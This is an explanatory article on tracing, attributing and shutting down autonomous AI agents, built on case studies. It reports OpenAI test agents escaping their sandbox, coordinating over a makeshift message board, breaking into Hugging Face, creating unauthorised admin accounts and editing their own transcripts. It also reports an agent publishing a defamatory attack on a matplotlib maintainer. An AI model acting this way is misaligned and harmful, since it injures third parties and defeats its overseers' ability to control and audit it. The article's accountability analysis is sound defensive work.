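# Accountability for autonomous AI agents: who started an agent, whether it is still needed, and why it is still running

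## The three questions and the terms they need

Accountability for AI agents is the problem of tracing an automated system's actions to people who can explain the system, answer for it and stop it. An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it use tools to take actions, such as sending email, querying a database or running code, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same definition. Programs can start agents as easily as people can, and an agent can keep working after the person who wanted it has changed jobs. So a company can find an active agent on its network that nobody there can account for.

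Anyone who comes across such an agent has three questions:

1. Who or what started it?
2. Is it still needed?
3. Why is it still active?

The three questions call for different kinds of evidence. Records show who started an agent, if someone kept them. Whether the agent is still needed is a judgement that no log contains, so a person who knows its purpose has to make it. Why it is still running is a technical fact about the present. Answering one question may not answer another. An investigator may know which employee set up an agent in March and still not know whether the company wants it in December.

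Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and that it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In one such case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 a break-in by an autonomous agent framework whose source was at first unknown, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

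### Model, agent and instance

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers produced by training. It does nothing on its own, but it becomes an agent when someone puts software around it. According to Microsoft, an agent consists of a model that makes decisions, a memory, a set of tools and an "orchestration layer". This layer is a loop that takes in information, has the model reason about it and carries out the next action, until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point.

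An instance is one running copy of an agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same configuration (instructions, tools and permissions) may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. An investigation therefore has to determine whether a problem lies in the model, the configuration or a single instance. A flaw in a model can show up in every agent built on it, and a bad instruction in a configuration affects every instance of that configuration. But if an attacker hijacks one instance through a poisoned web page, the rest may be working properly, and shutting them all down would be a mistake. Chan and colleagues want identifiers for instances for this reason. They define an instance narrowly, as roughly one chat session, and count a regenerated reply as a new instance. For agents that run for weeks, "one running copy" is a more workable definition.

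### How an agent starts

To spawn an agent is to start a new instance of it. A person can do this by typing a request, but software often does it instead. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a feature for unattended work called routines. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* defines a routine as a saved configuration that consists of a prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connections to other services. A routine can have up to three kinds of trigger: a schedule, a request from another program, and an event in a repository, such as a proposed code change. For example, a code reviewer might run every night, whenever a deployment script calls it, and whenever someone proposes a change. Three instances of that reviewer on one day could then have three different immediate causes, even though they all result from one person's decision, perhaps made months earlier.

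Agents also create other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes sub-agents, which do part of a task under the parent's direction and often disappear when the task is complete, from copies, which persist and work on their own. Under current arrangements, an agent can create either kind without registration or any record of the legal authority under which the new agent acts. This makes agents harder to stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that halting an agent may also require halting its sub-agents, and that methods for determining when an agent has created one were lacking.

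A lineage would help investigators by recording which person, program or agent started each instance, back to the first human decision. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells one instance to run a personalised influence campaign, and that instance then creates many descendants, each aimed at a different target. An investigator who catches one descendant needs the lineage to link it to its ancestor.

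A lineage is easy to confuse with a delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants that passed authority from a person or organisation to an agent and on to further agents. The two often coincide, but they differ when an agent hands part of its job to another agent that was already running. This extends the delegation chain but leaves the lineage unchanged, because no new agent was started.

### Who answers for an agent

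The "owner" of an agent can mean at least five things. Suppose a property company offers landlords an agent that reads tenants' repair requests and books tradespeople.

| Role | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The landlord whose flat needs a plumber |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it | A hosting firm |
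| Technical owner | The person who can configure the agent and manage its credentials | The freelance engineer who set it up |
| Sponsor | The named person or group that answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should continue | The property company's head of repairs |
| Legally responsible party | The person or organisation that must answer in law for what the agent does | The property company, under its contracts |

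If the engineer leaves, nobody can change the agent's settings properly, but the hosting firm can still switch it off. If the head of repairs leaves, everything keeps working, which is arguably worse, because nobody is left whose job is to decide that the agent should stop. The agent is then orphaned, meaning that it is still enabled but no current person answers for it. The usual safeguard is recertification, which suspends the agent unless its sponsor periodically decides that it should continue. Microsoft builds the split between technical owner and sponsor into its own products, reasoning that the people who understand an agent's business purpose are often not the people who should have technical control over it.

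"Principal" comes from law and economics. Kolt (2026) applies both the common law of agency and the economic theory of principal-agent problems to AI agents. Both address the problem that someone who delegates a task knows less than the delegate about how it is going and cannot take the delegate's loyalty for granted. Kolt doubts that the standard remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Security engineers use the word more loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts users, operators, lead agents, sub-agents and even tools as layers of principals. This looser sense suits the design of access controls, but the legal sense is better for accountability because the chain of principals always ends at a person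 or an organisation.

Accountability has to end with a person or organisation because no sanction reaches the agent itself, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) sets out one natural reading, in which the law would treat an AI as property and hold whoever uses it as a tool liable for the results, though the article concedes that opinions differ where the AI ignores explicit instructions. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework made for autonomous agents. Much therefore depends in practice on whether anyone can reconstruct the ownership chain, which links an instance through its configuration, its technical owner and its sponsor to a legally responsible person or organisation.

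Owning an agent is different from delegating authority to it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines ownership as what binds an agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation as a temporary right to act. The landlord's permission to book plumbers might lapse when the flat is sold, but the property company would still be responsible for the agent.

### Credentials, tokens and revocation

An agent uses credentials to get into other systems. A credential is a secret or signed statement that lets its holder prove an identity or use a service. The crudest kind is the API key, a long password that one program sends to another. Anyone who has the key can use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, stresses that API keys do not prove identity at all, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

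A token is a credential, usually short-lived, that specifies what its holder may do. These permissions tend to be coarse. A token might permit "send email" without recording which task the email belongs to, who may receive it, or who sponsors the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation whitepaper, recommends tokens that name both the user who granted authority and the agent using it. Without both names, services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it.

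Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. Some credentials are easier to revoke than others. Surapani and colleagues rate revocation of fixed API keys as manual and irregular, while the identities that cloud systems issue to running programs are short-lived and easy to replace. In some designs, an agent can give a sub-agent a copy of its token with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because a user who cuts off the first agent has no clear way to cut off the copies. Limiting a token to a fixed number of operations partly addresses this, since it limits the damage if revocation comes late.

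Revoking a credential also leaves the agent's registration in place, so someone could issue the agent a new credential. South therefore wants the identity permanently removed when an agent is finished. Surapani and colleagues would keep four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody mistakes revocation for deletion and the audit record survives. An investigator has reason to prefer the retired entry. Removing the identity prevents it from doing further harm, but deleting its history as well would destroy the best evidence of who started the agent.

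### What keeps an agent active

If the property company decides it no longer wants its repairs agent, four things may still be keeping it active. Ending one does not necessarily end the others.

The running process, the program executing at this moment, is the most visible. The hosting firm can kill that instance, but if a trigger remains, another will start tonight or the next time a tenant writes in. Whether the trigger still fires can depend on where it sits. Anthropic offers local scheduled tasks, which start only while the app is open and the computer is awake, and cloud ones, which run even when the computer is off. If an employee shuts a laptop and goes on holiday, the local tasks pause but the cloud tasks keep running.

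Removing every trigger prevents new instances of the agent from starting, but it doesn't stop one that is already running or cancel the agent's live credentials. A forgotten copy of the agent, or a thief, can still use the key to the booking service. Revoking the key makes bookings fail, but the process keeps running, costing money and retaining any other access it has.

An agent also needs computing that someone pays for, which includes the servers and the use of the model. The process stops when the money does, but an unpaid bill does not make the agent's keys expire, and anyone with the saved configuration can run it on another machine. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction about agents that outlive their owners, starts from the ordinary arrangement in which one human funds the agent, supplies its computing, sets its goal and answers for the consequences. Switching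 an agent off is fairly simple when one person does all of that. In a company, the finance department may pay the cloud bill, an engineer may hold the keys and another team may control the schedule, and each can reasonably assume that someone else has switched the agent off.

A kill switch is a control that immediately stops an agent or its power to act. Whether the agent stays stopped depends on which of these four things the switch acts on.

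### Why ordinary accounts fit badly

Organisations already manage access with two kinds of account. A staff account belongs to one person, and the organisation opens and closes it based on personnel records. A service account belongs to a program. Microsoft designed its standard service accounts for "static, deterministic workloads", meaning programs that do the same thing each time. An agent, by contrast, chooses its tools as it works and may act on text that a stranger wrote.

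A staff account is also meant for one person, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them and run many instances at once. Otsuka and colleagues see no way to enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to particular hardware. Agents' lifespans also vary widely, from minutes to years for an agent that runs on a schedule. Microsoft describes workflows that create and destroy agents thousands of times a day, which a quarterly access review would miss. NIST warns that teams deploy short-lived agents without making their credentials equally short-lived, so the credentials outlast the agents. A departing employee has a leaving date, but Surapani and colleagues list many events that should prompt revocation for an agent, including a completed task, a changed prompt or a new model.

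Sharing credentials among agents hampers an investigation most. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures indicating that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others lend them human credentials. If ten agents use one key, the log shows the key but not which agent used it. Giving each user a separate account does not help much, because one user's agents still can't be told apart. The problem gets worse when agents create other agents, because a sub-agent may use its parent's key or have its own credentials that no administrator issued by hand.

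Specialists disagree about how new these problems are. NIST sees bad habits such as shared passwords and permanent keys as the same ones that have troubled identity management for decades, and wants to build on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues think identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. NIST has the better case for an agent inside one company, and South agrees that current standards work well there. Those standards fall short when agents delegate to other agents or move between organisations. Some basic choices also remain open. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only as long as its task.

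When agents are numerous and short-lived, stopping them individually also becomes less practical. Per-account control acts on one named account at a time, so an administrator has to find each agent first. Policy-level control applies a rule to every agent that meets a condition, including agents created later. For instance, Anthropic lets the owner of a company's plan switch off routines for all members with a single setting. Such a rule still depends on the system recognising which accounts are agents. An agent that runs under an employee's login looks like the employee, so a rule written for agents won't apply to it.

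## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the agents were its own. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's August technical report, which is the company's account of its own failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of part of the incident.

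The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, environments meant to have no contact with the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server running Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes could all reach that server, and they found each other there.

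### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in, when an agent could not get a file it needed. On May 12 it left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file. The next day more agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26 agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, as well as instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response.

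On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. Even so, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. Someone had started the run on purpose and presumably still wanted the results, which may have made the activity look less alarming than if a stranger had been behind it. OpenAI has since begun to define which agent behaviour requires escalation and who may halt it, which suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

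A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that something had taken administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, even though responders to the June alert had identified it.

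OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8 agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. OpenAI's researchers described this in a conference talk, which Nextgov covers in *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July 5 shutdown had dealt with the server and the credentials, but OpenAI then launched more agents on the same kind of task.

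The tasks were a large part of the problem. ExploitGym has 898 of them, and no model has solved 198 of these in OpenAI's tests. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task had no legitimate way to finish, but it could use its whole budget, in some cases enough to run for days, looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI still needed the evaluation as a whole, but not the agents given impossible tasks. With tens of thousands of agents running, it is hard to see how anyone could have picked those out by hand.

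### How the two companies found the match

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company had learned on its own by July 16. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it first tried to analyse with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Within hours, the company had reconstructed the order of events and the list of credentials that the intruder had touched.

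Hugging Face reasonably concluded from this that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on software for security research. It couldn't identify the model, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a downloaded unrestricted model. Most of the agents actually ran on an unreleased research model that only a few people at OpenAI used.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

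OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders again traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but at first they saw no link to Hugging Face. The activity was aimed at OpenAI's own infrastructure and had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Responders found the link when they discovered that agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced.

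Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the network name (hostname) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

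The credentials alone would not have shown that both companies were seeing the same incident. Stolen credentials are often shared, and these agents posted theirs where others could pick them up, so two unrelated intruders could have held the same ones. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a common incident possible. The hostname is better evidence because it belonged to one company, though an outside hacker who had taken over the server might have left the same trace. The storage account links the intrusion to OpenAI's test, since Hugging Face found it in the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to agents in the test. All of this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

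Hugging Face probably could not have established alone that the traffic came from OpenAI's test agents. The hostname might have led it to OpenAI, but only OpenAI's records could rule out an employee or an intruder. OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and the message board where agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials since July 10. It could have learned from these records that its agents had entered Hugging Face, but not what Hugging Face had noticed or which credentials it had replaced. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible but is a judgement made with hindsight.

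ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI was unaware of the escape until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI made the connection four days after that post, according to its own dates.

### From a company to a single instance

After the match identified the company, investigators still had to find out which agents had done what. OpenAI had made this harder by giving many workloads the same credential for the package server, so the credential showed only that a request came from one of them. To narrow it down, an investigator needs something that differs between instances, such as a network address or a transcript that contains the request.

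On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. This did little to improve attribution because, according to Willison, the message board that agents set up on July 8 used a part of the server that required no login.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with its users' accounts. On July 10 an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Any agent that read the board could then act as one of those users on Hugging Face. An action under one of these accounts could therefore have come from any of hundreds of agents, and the account's owner was probably the least likely source.

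The most thorough outside attempt to trace individual agents is the review by Wijk and colleagues. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and could redact non-public information. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries.

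Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure of 1,200 looks fairly reliable, since a simple text search for use of the board found 1,196 transcripts, but the figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on judging what each agent was doing.

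To check how complete their material was, the reviewers searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Tracing messages this way is slow, and the reviewers also had to estimate when each action happened because the transcripts didn't record it.

The names on the board didn't reliably identify who was posting, because any agent could post under any name. On July 13 an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period under review. A signature shows that whoever claimed a name earlier is still using it, but not who launched the instance or who answers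 for it. In at least one case, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The review has some large gaps. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the material dates from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation, so the review can't confirm OpenAI's account of the shutdown. The reviewers had far too much material to read, so they left most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered parts of their own transcripts, which makes the transcripts weak evidence.

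### Work that agents gave each other

A record of what launched each agent would be very simple. OpenAI's researchers started several large experiments, and those experiments launched thousands of agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, so the record would show no links between them, even though much of what they did came from one another.

On July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and started the main message board with a post asking for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 shared its notes with the second agent, which then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Those agents often delegated parts of the work to others. The reviewers randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the second agent.

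The attack on Hugging Face developed in much the same way. On July 9 PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone on the board had Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c followed up on July 10 and found some. Early the next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to release data they should not have. Another agent reproduced the result, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 got further into the servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

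It is hard to say who started the attack. The agents' lineage leads back to the researchers who launched the experiments, but they had not asked for an attack. The message board leads to several agents, none of which had spawned any of the others. A delegation chain doesn't fit well either, because the agents that handed out work had no authority to grant. The reviewers needed a record of which agent had read which message before it acted, and they could piece one together only because OpenAI had kept both the board and the transcripts. The instance identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would have made this easier, but the reviewers would still have needed the messages.

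The attack's end had little to do with anyone deciding to stop the agents. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The reviewers think an external process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI did not raise the alarm for another week. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, their stolen credentials stopped working, but the agents kept running. One of them mistook the errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

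### The shutdown

OpenAI's deliberate shutdown of the agents began on July 19 and took ten days. The steps targeted different things that were keeping the agents active or could have restarted them.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What this acted on |
|---|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the evaluation | Running instances |
| First hours of July 20 | Ended six workloads that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created | What the agents had left behind |
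| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all and removed it from the index of evaluations | The means of starting new instances |
| By July 23 | Received reports that all workloads using the research model's family had stopped, and locked down the models' files | The model family |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | The model and its derivatives |
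| July 29 | Found and stopped one more checkpoint from the same family | A copy that the earlier steps had missed |

The cleanup of accounts and files mattered because an agent's access can outlast the agent. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test came across key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access. Killing every agent from the earlier runs would not have prevented this. The 22 administrator accounts posed a similar danger. No employee had asked for them, so no employee's departure would have prompted anyone to close them.

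The dates of July 23 and July 25 are hard to reconcile. If every workload involving the model family had stopped by July 23, nothing should have been left to stop two days later. OpenAI said the workloads "were reported shut down", which may mean the reports were wrong or incomplete.

They were certainly incomplete in one respect, because OpenAI missed this checkpoint until July 29. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. A training run can produce many, and a researcher can load one for an experiment and then forget about it. OpenAI doesn't say why it missed this one, but describes it as "low-traffic". People searching for running models tend to look for activity, and this one showed little. If that is why OpenAI missed it, the checkpoint resembled an orphaned agent in that it was still available but hardly used, and nobody was thinking about whether it should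 be there.

To catch it by July 23, OpenAI would have needed an inventory of every checkpoint in the family, including models derived from it, and of every place where a copy was stored. The inventory would also have needed to show which copies were loaded and able to answer requests, even idle ones. Each entry would have needed the name of a person who could say what the copy was for and whether it was still needed. Someone would also have had to compare the inventory with what the machines were running, because a list compiled from launch requests misses anything that people started another way.

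OpenAI is now developing policy-level controls that can find and halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. These would probably have made the work on July 19 and 20 much easier. It is less clear that they would have caught the checkpoint, which may not have been running an evaluation. A rule that covers a whole model family works only if every copy is labeled as part of that family.

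Making a pause the default may do more good. In June the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On June 27 the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so if the alert had counted as severe, the procedure would have called for them to pause the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

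### What outsiders found later

A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the incident had involved four accounts on four outside services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's reconstruction of July 27 added a detailed timeline and counts of the intruder's actions to its earlier account.

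In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence of an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The earliest activity dates from May 13, when the agents used the accounts to upload oddly formatted files to Hugging Face. Wiedermann-Moeller and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in but found no evidence that they had succeeded. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence linking this activity to the July break-in.

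OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event in its report, but the report covers at most part of it. In the report, OpenAI describes one agent that used one publicly exposed credential on May 13 to look for a missing file, and mentions no second account and no files sent to Hugging Face that day. The earliest confirmed file in its timeline that agents wrote to any outside platform is from May 26, almost two weeks later. Perhaps OpenAI doesn't count the May 13 files as "written" to the platform, or its investigation missed them. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had privately notified Hugging Face of the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged, which suggests that at least some of it was new.

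The attribution here rests on different evidence from the match in July. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, both judged the activity consistent with the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than a shared hostname, since another company's agents might behave the same way. But OpenAI did not dispute that the agents were its own, which matters more than the resemblance. Hegel wants AI companies to release more data when their agents affect other organisations' systems, which would let outsiders rely less on resemblance.

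OpenAI was also slow to recognise its agents elsewhere. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of its AI's role in malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. Evidently, a company that holds its agents' transcripts can still miss such activity if nobody searches them.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in if it had caught the May 13 activity at the time. He may be right, but the agents carried on after OpenAI's staff noticed disallowed internet access later in May, and again after staff traced the June alert to its source within the company.

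## Agents behind anonymous accounts

Hugging Face and OpenAI could trace the July break-in because each had records to compare with the other's. But someone who encounters an agent on a public website usually knows only the account it posts from. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and the person who ran it has come forward only anonymously. In July, agents used fake accounts against a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing them. AISI was able to stop them within about an hour of its first alert only because the agents were its own.

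### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request (a proposed code change) from an account on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed it because matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post mixed his coding history with personal information from the internet and details the agent had made up. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked.

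Shambaugh found that the agent had been active without a break from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and that it published the attack eight hours into that period. He wrote his first post about the attack on Thursday, February 12, and his second the next day, so the Tuesday was February 10. Longterm Wiki gives the same date for the pull request. The attack therefore went up in the early hours of February 11, and the operator came forward about six days later, around February 17.

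### What the account's activity could show

It was easy to suspect that the account belonged to an AI agent. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short note with the same title as Shambaugh's post, pointed to the crabs and lobsters in the account's profile, a running joke among users of OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. But a person could also put them in a profile. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to an "alleged AI agent" and noted that people had often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there.

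The best public evidence came from timestamps. Shambaugh had asked for statistics on the account's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract them from GitHub. For one stretch of 59 hours, the account acted at regular intervals, day and night. One person working by hand would have needed sleep, but several people working in shifts could have done it, or one person with a simple script. The speed of the writing makes those explanations less likely. The agent researched Shambaugh and published two posts of around 1,000 words each, back to back, faster than Shambaugh thinks anyone could have done by hand. He estimates a 5% chance that a human wrote the attack, or had a chatbot write it, without an agent.

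The timestamps over those 59 hours are good evidence that software was doing the work, but weak evidence about whether a person had told the agent to attack. An operator could have given that instruction in one short private message without changing the public record, or it could have been in the agent's configuration from the start.

The times of the agent's activity didn't show where the operator lived either. The quiet hours of a human account often indicate its owner's time zone. Shambaugh tried this kind of analysis, but much of the agent's activity was replies to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

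The agent's own comments were no better as evidence. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight. An agent may have no reliable information about who started it beyond what someone wrote in its files.

### The operator's story

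The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator, it was an OpenClaw instance with its own accounts, running on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) kept separate from the operator's personal data. The operator also reported switching between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. If this is true, one company's model might have researched Shambaugh while another's wrote the attack, and neither company would have had the whole sequence in its logs.

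The operator had also told the agent to schedule reminders for almost everything, such as checking for mentions, finding projects and answering comments, and to manage these reminders itself. So a schedule the agent had written directly triggered much of its activity. That activity still traces back to the operator, who set up the agent, but the agent needed no further human decision to keep going. The operator said their messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

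The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Taken literally, one line of the statement means that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but from the context, a "not" seems to be missing.

Very little of this has independent support. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, which is decent evidence that whoever wrote it controlled the blog, though someone with a stolen login could also have posted it. Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh had proposed a stricter test, in which a claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have linked the claimant to the account, but it wouldn't have shown who launched the agent. He doesn't say whether the operator took the test, and he still calls the operator unverifiable.

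The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It matches a version the agent posted separately, except that the agent's version lacks the last several lines. The match is weak evidence, since one person could have supplied both. The details about the virtual machine, the several providers and the private messages come only from the operator. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location and background but withheld them to avoid starting a witch hunt.

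Even a genuine copy of the file wouldn't establish who was responsible for its contents. It contained instructions not to "stand down" and to champion free speech, and the operator claimed not to know when those lines had appeared. OpenClaw's default file includes text inviting the agent to edit it. A misspelled line calling the agent a "scientific programming God" looks like a human's work, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, which, unlike a single copy, might have shown who added what.

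Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, and at 20% that the operator ordered it or watched it happen and approved. That seems about right to me on the public record, except that no 

outsider can check most of the evidence that separates the two. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. On the other side, the attack stayed online after the agent had apologised for it, which suggests that nobody was managing the blog closely.

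The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator knew about the criticism, because the agent had reported it and the operator had told it to act more professionally. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wanted to see how the experiment would turn out. The operator may also have left the agent running because doing so took no effort. The agent managed its own schedule, and no employer or sponsor was asking whether anyone still needed it.

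### Who could have stopped it

Several parties could have interfered with MJ Rathbun, but most of them could have reached only part of it.

| Party | What it could have stopped | What could have continued |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib's maintainers | The agent's contributions to matplotlib | Its blog and its work on other projects |
| GitHub | Everything the agent did through its account, probably including updates to the blog | The running agent, which could have looked for another account |
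| A model provider | The agent's use of that company's models | The agent, using another company's models |
| The machine's host | The running agent and any schedules on that machine | The accounts, and any copy of the agent saved elsewhere |
| The operator | The agent, its schedules and its access to accounts and models | Copies in other people's hands |

Apart from the maintainers, GitHub was the only party an outsider could easily identify. The agent published its pull requests, comments and blog posts through GitHub's tools, so suspending its account would have stopped most of its public activity. Deleting the account would have been worse, because its history was nearly all the evidence there was. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

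A model provider could have cut the agent off only if it knew the agent belonged to one of its customers, and outsiders didn't know which models the agent used. Even if a provider had cut it off, the operator could have switched to another. Some OpenClaw agents run on models that people download to their own computers, so no provider can cut them off.

The operator did not say in the published statement whether the virtual machine was rented from a cloud company, which could have switched it off, or ran on a home computer, in which case the operator was also the host. Shambaugh wrote that no central party could shut such agents down and that finding the computer behind one was impossible in practice. "Impossible" may be too strong, because a court order to GitHub or a provider might have produced a name or a payment record, but a volunteer like Shambaugh had no such option.

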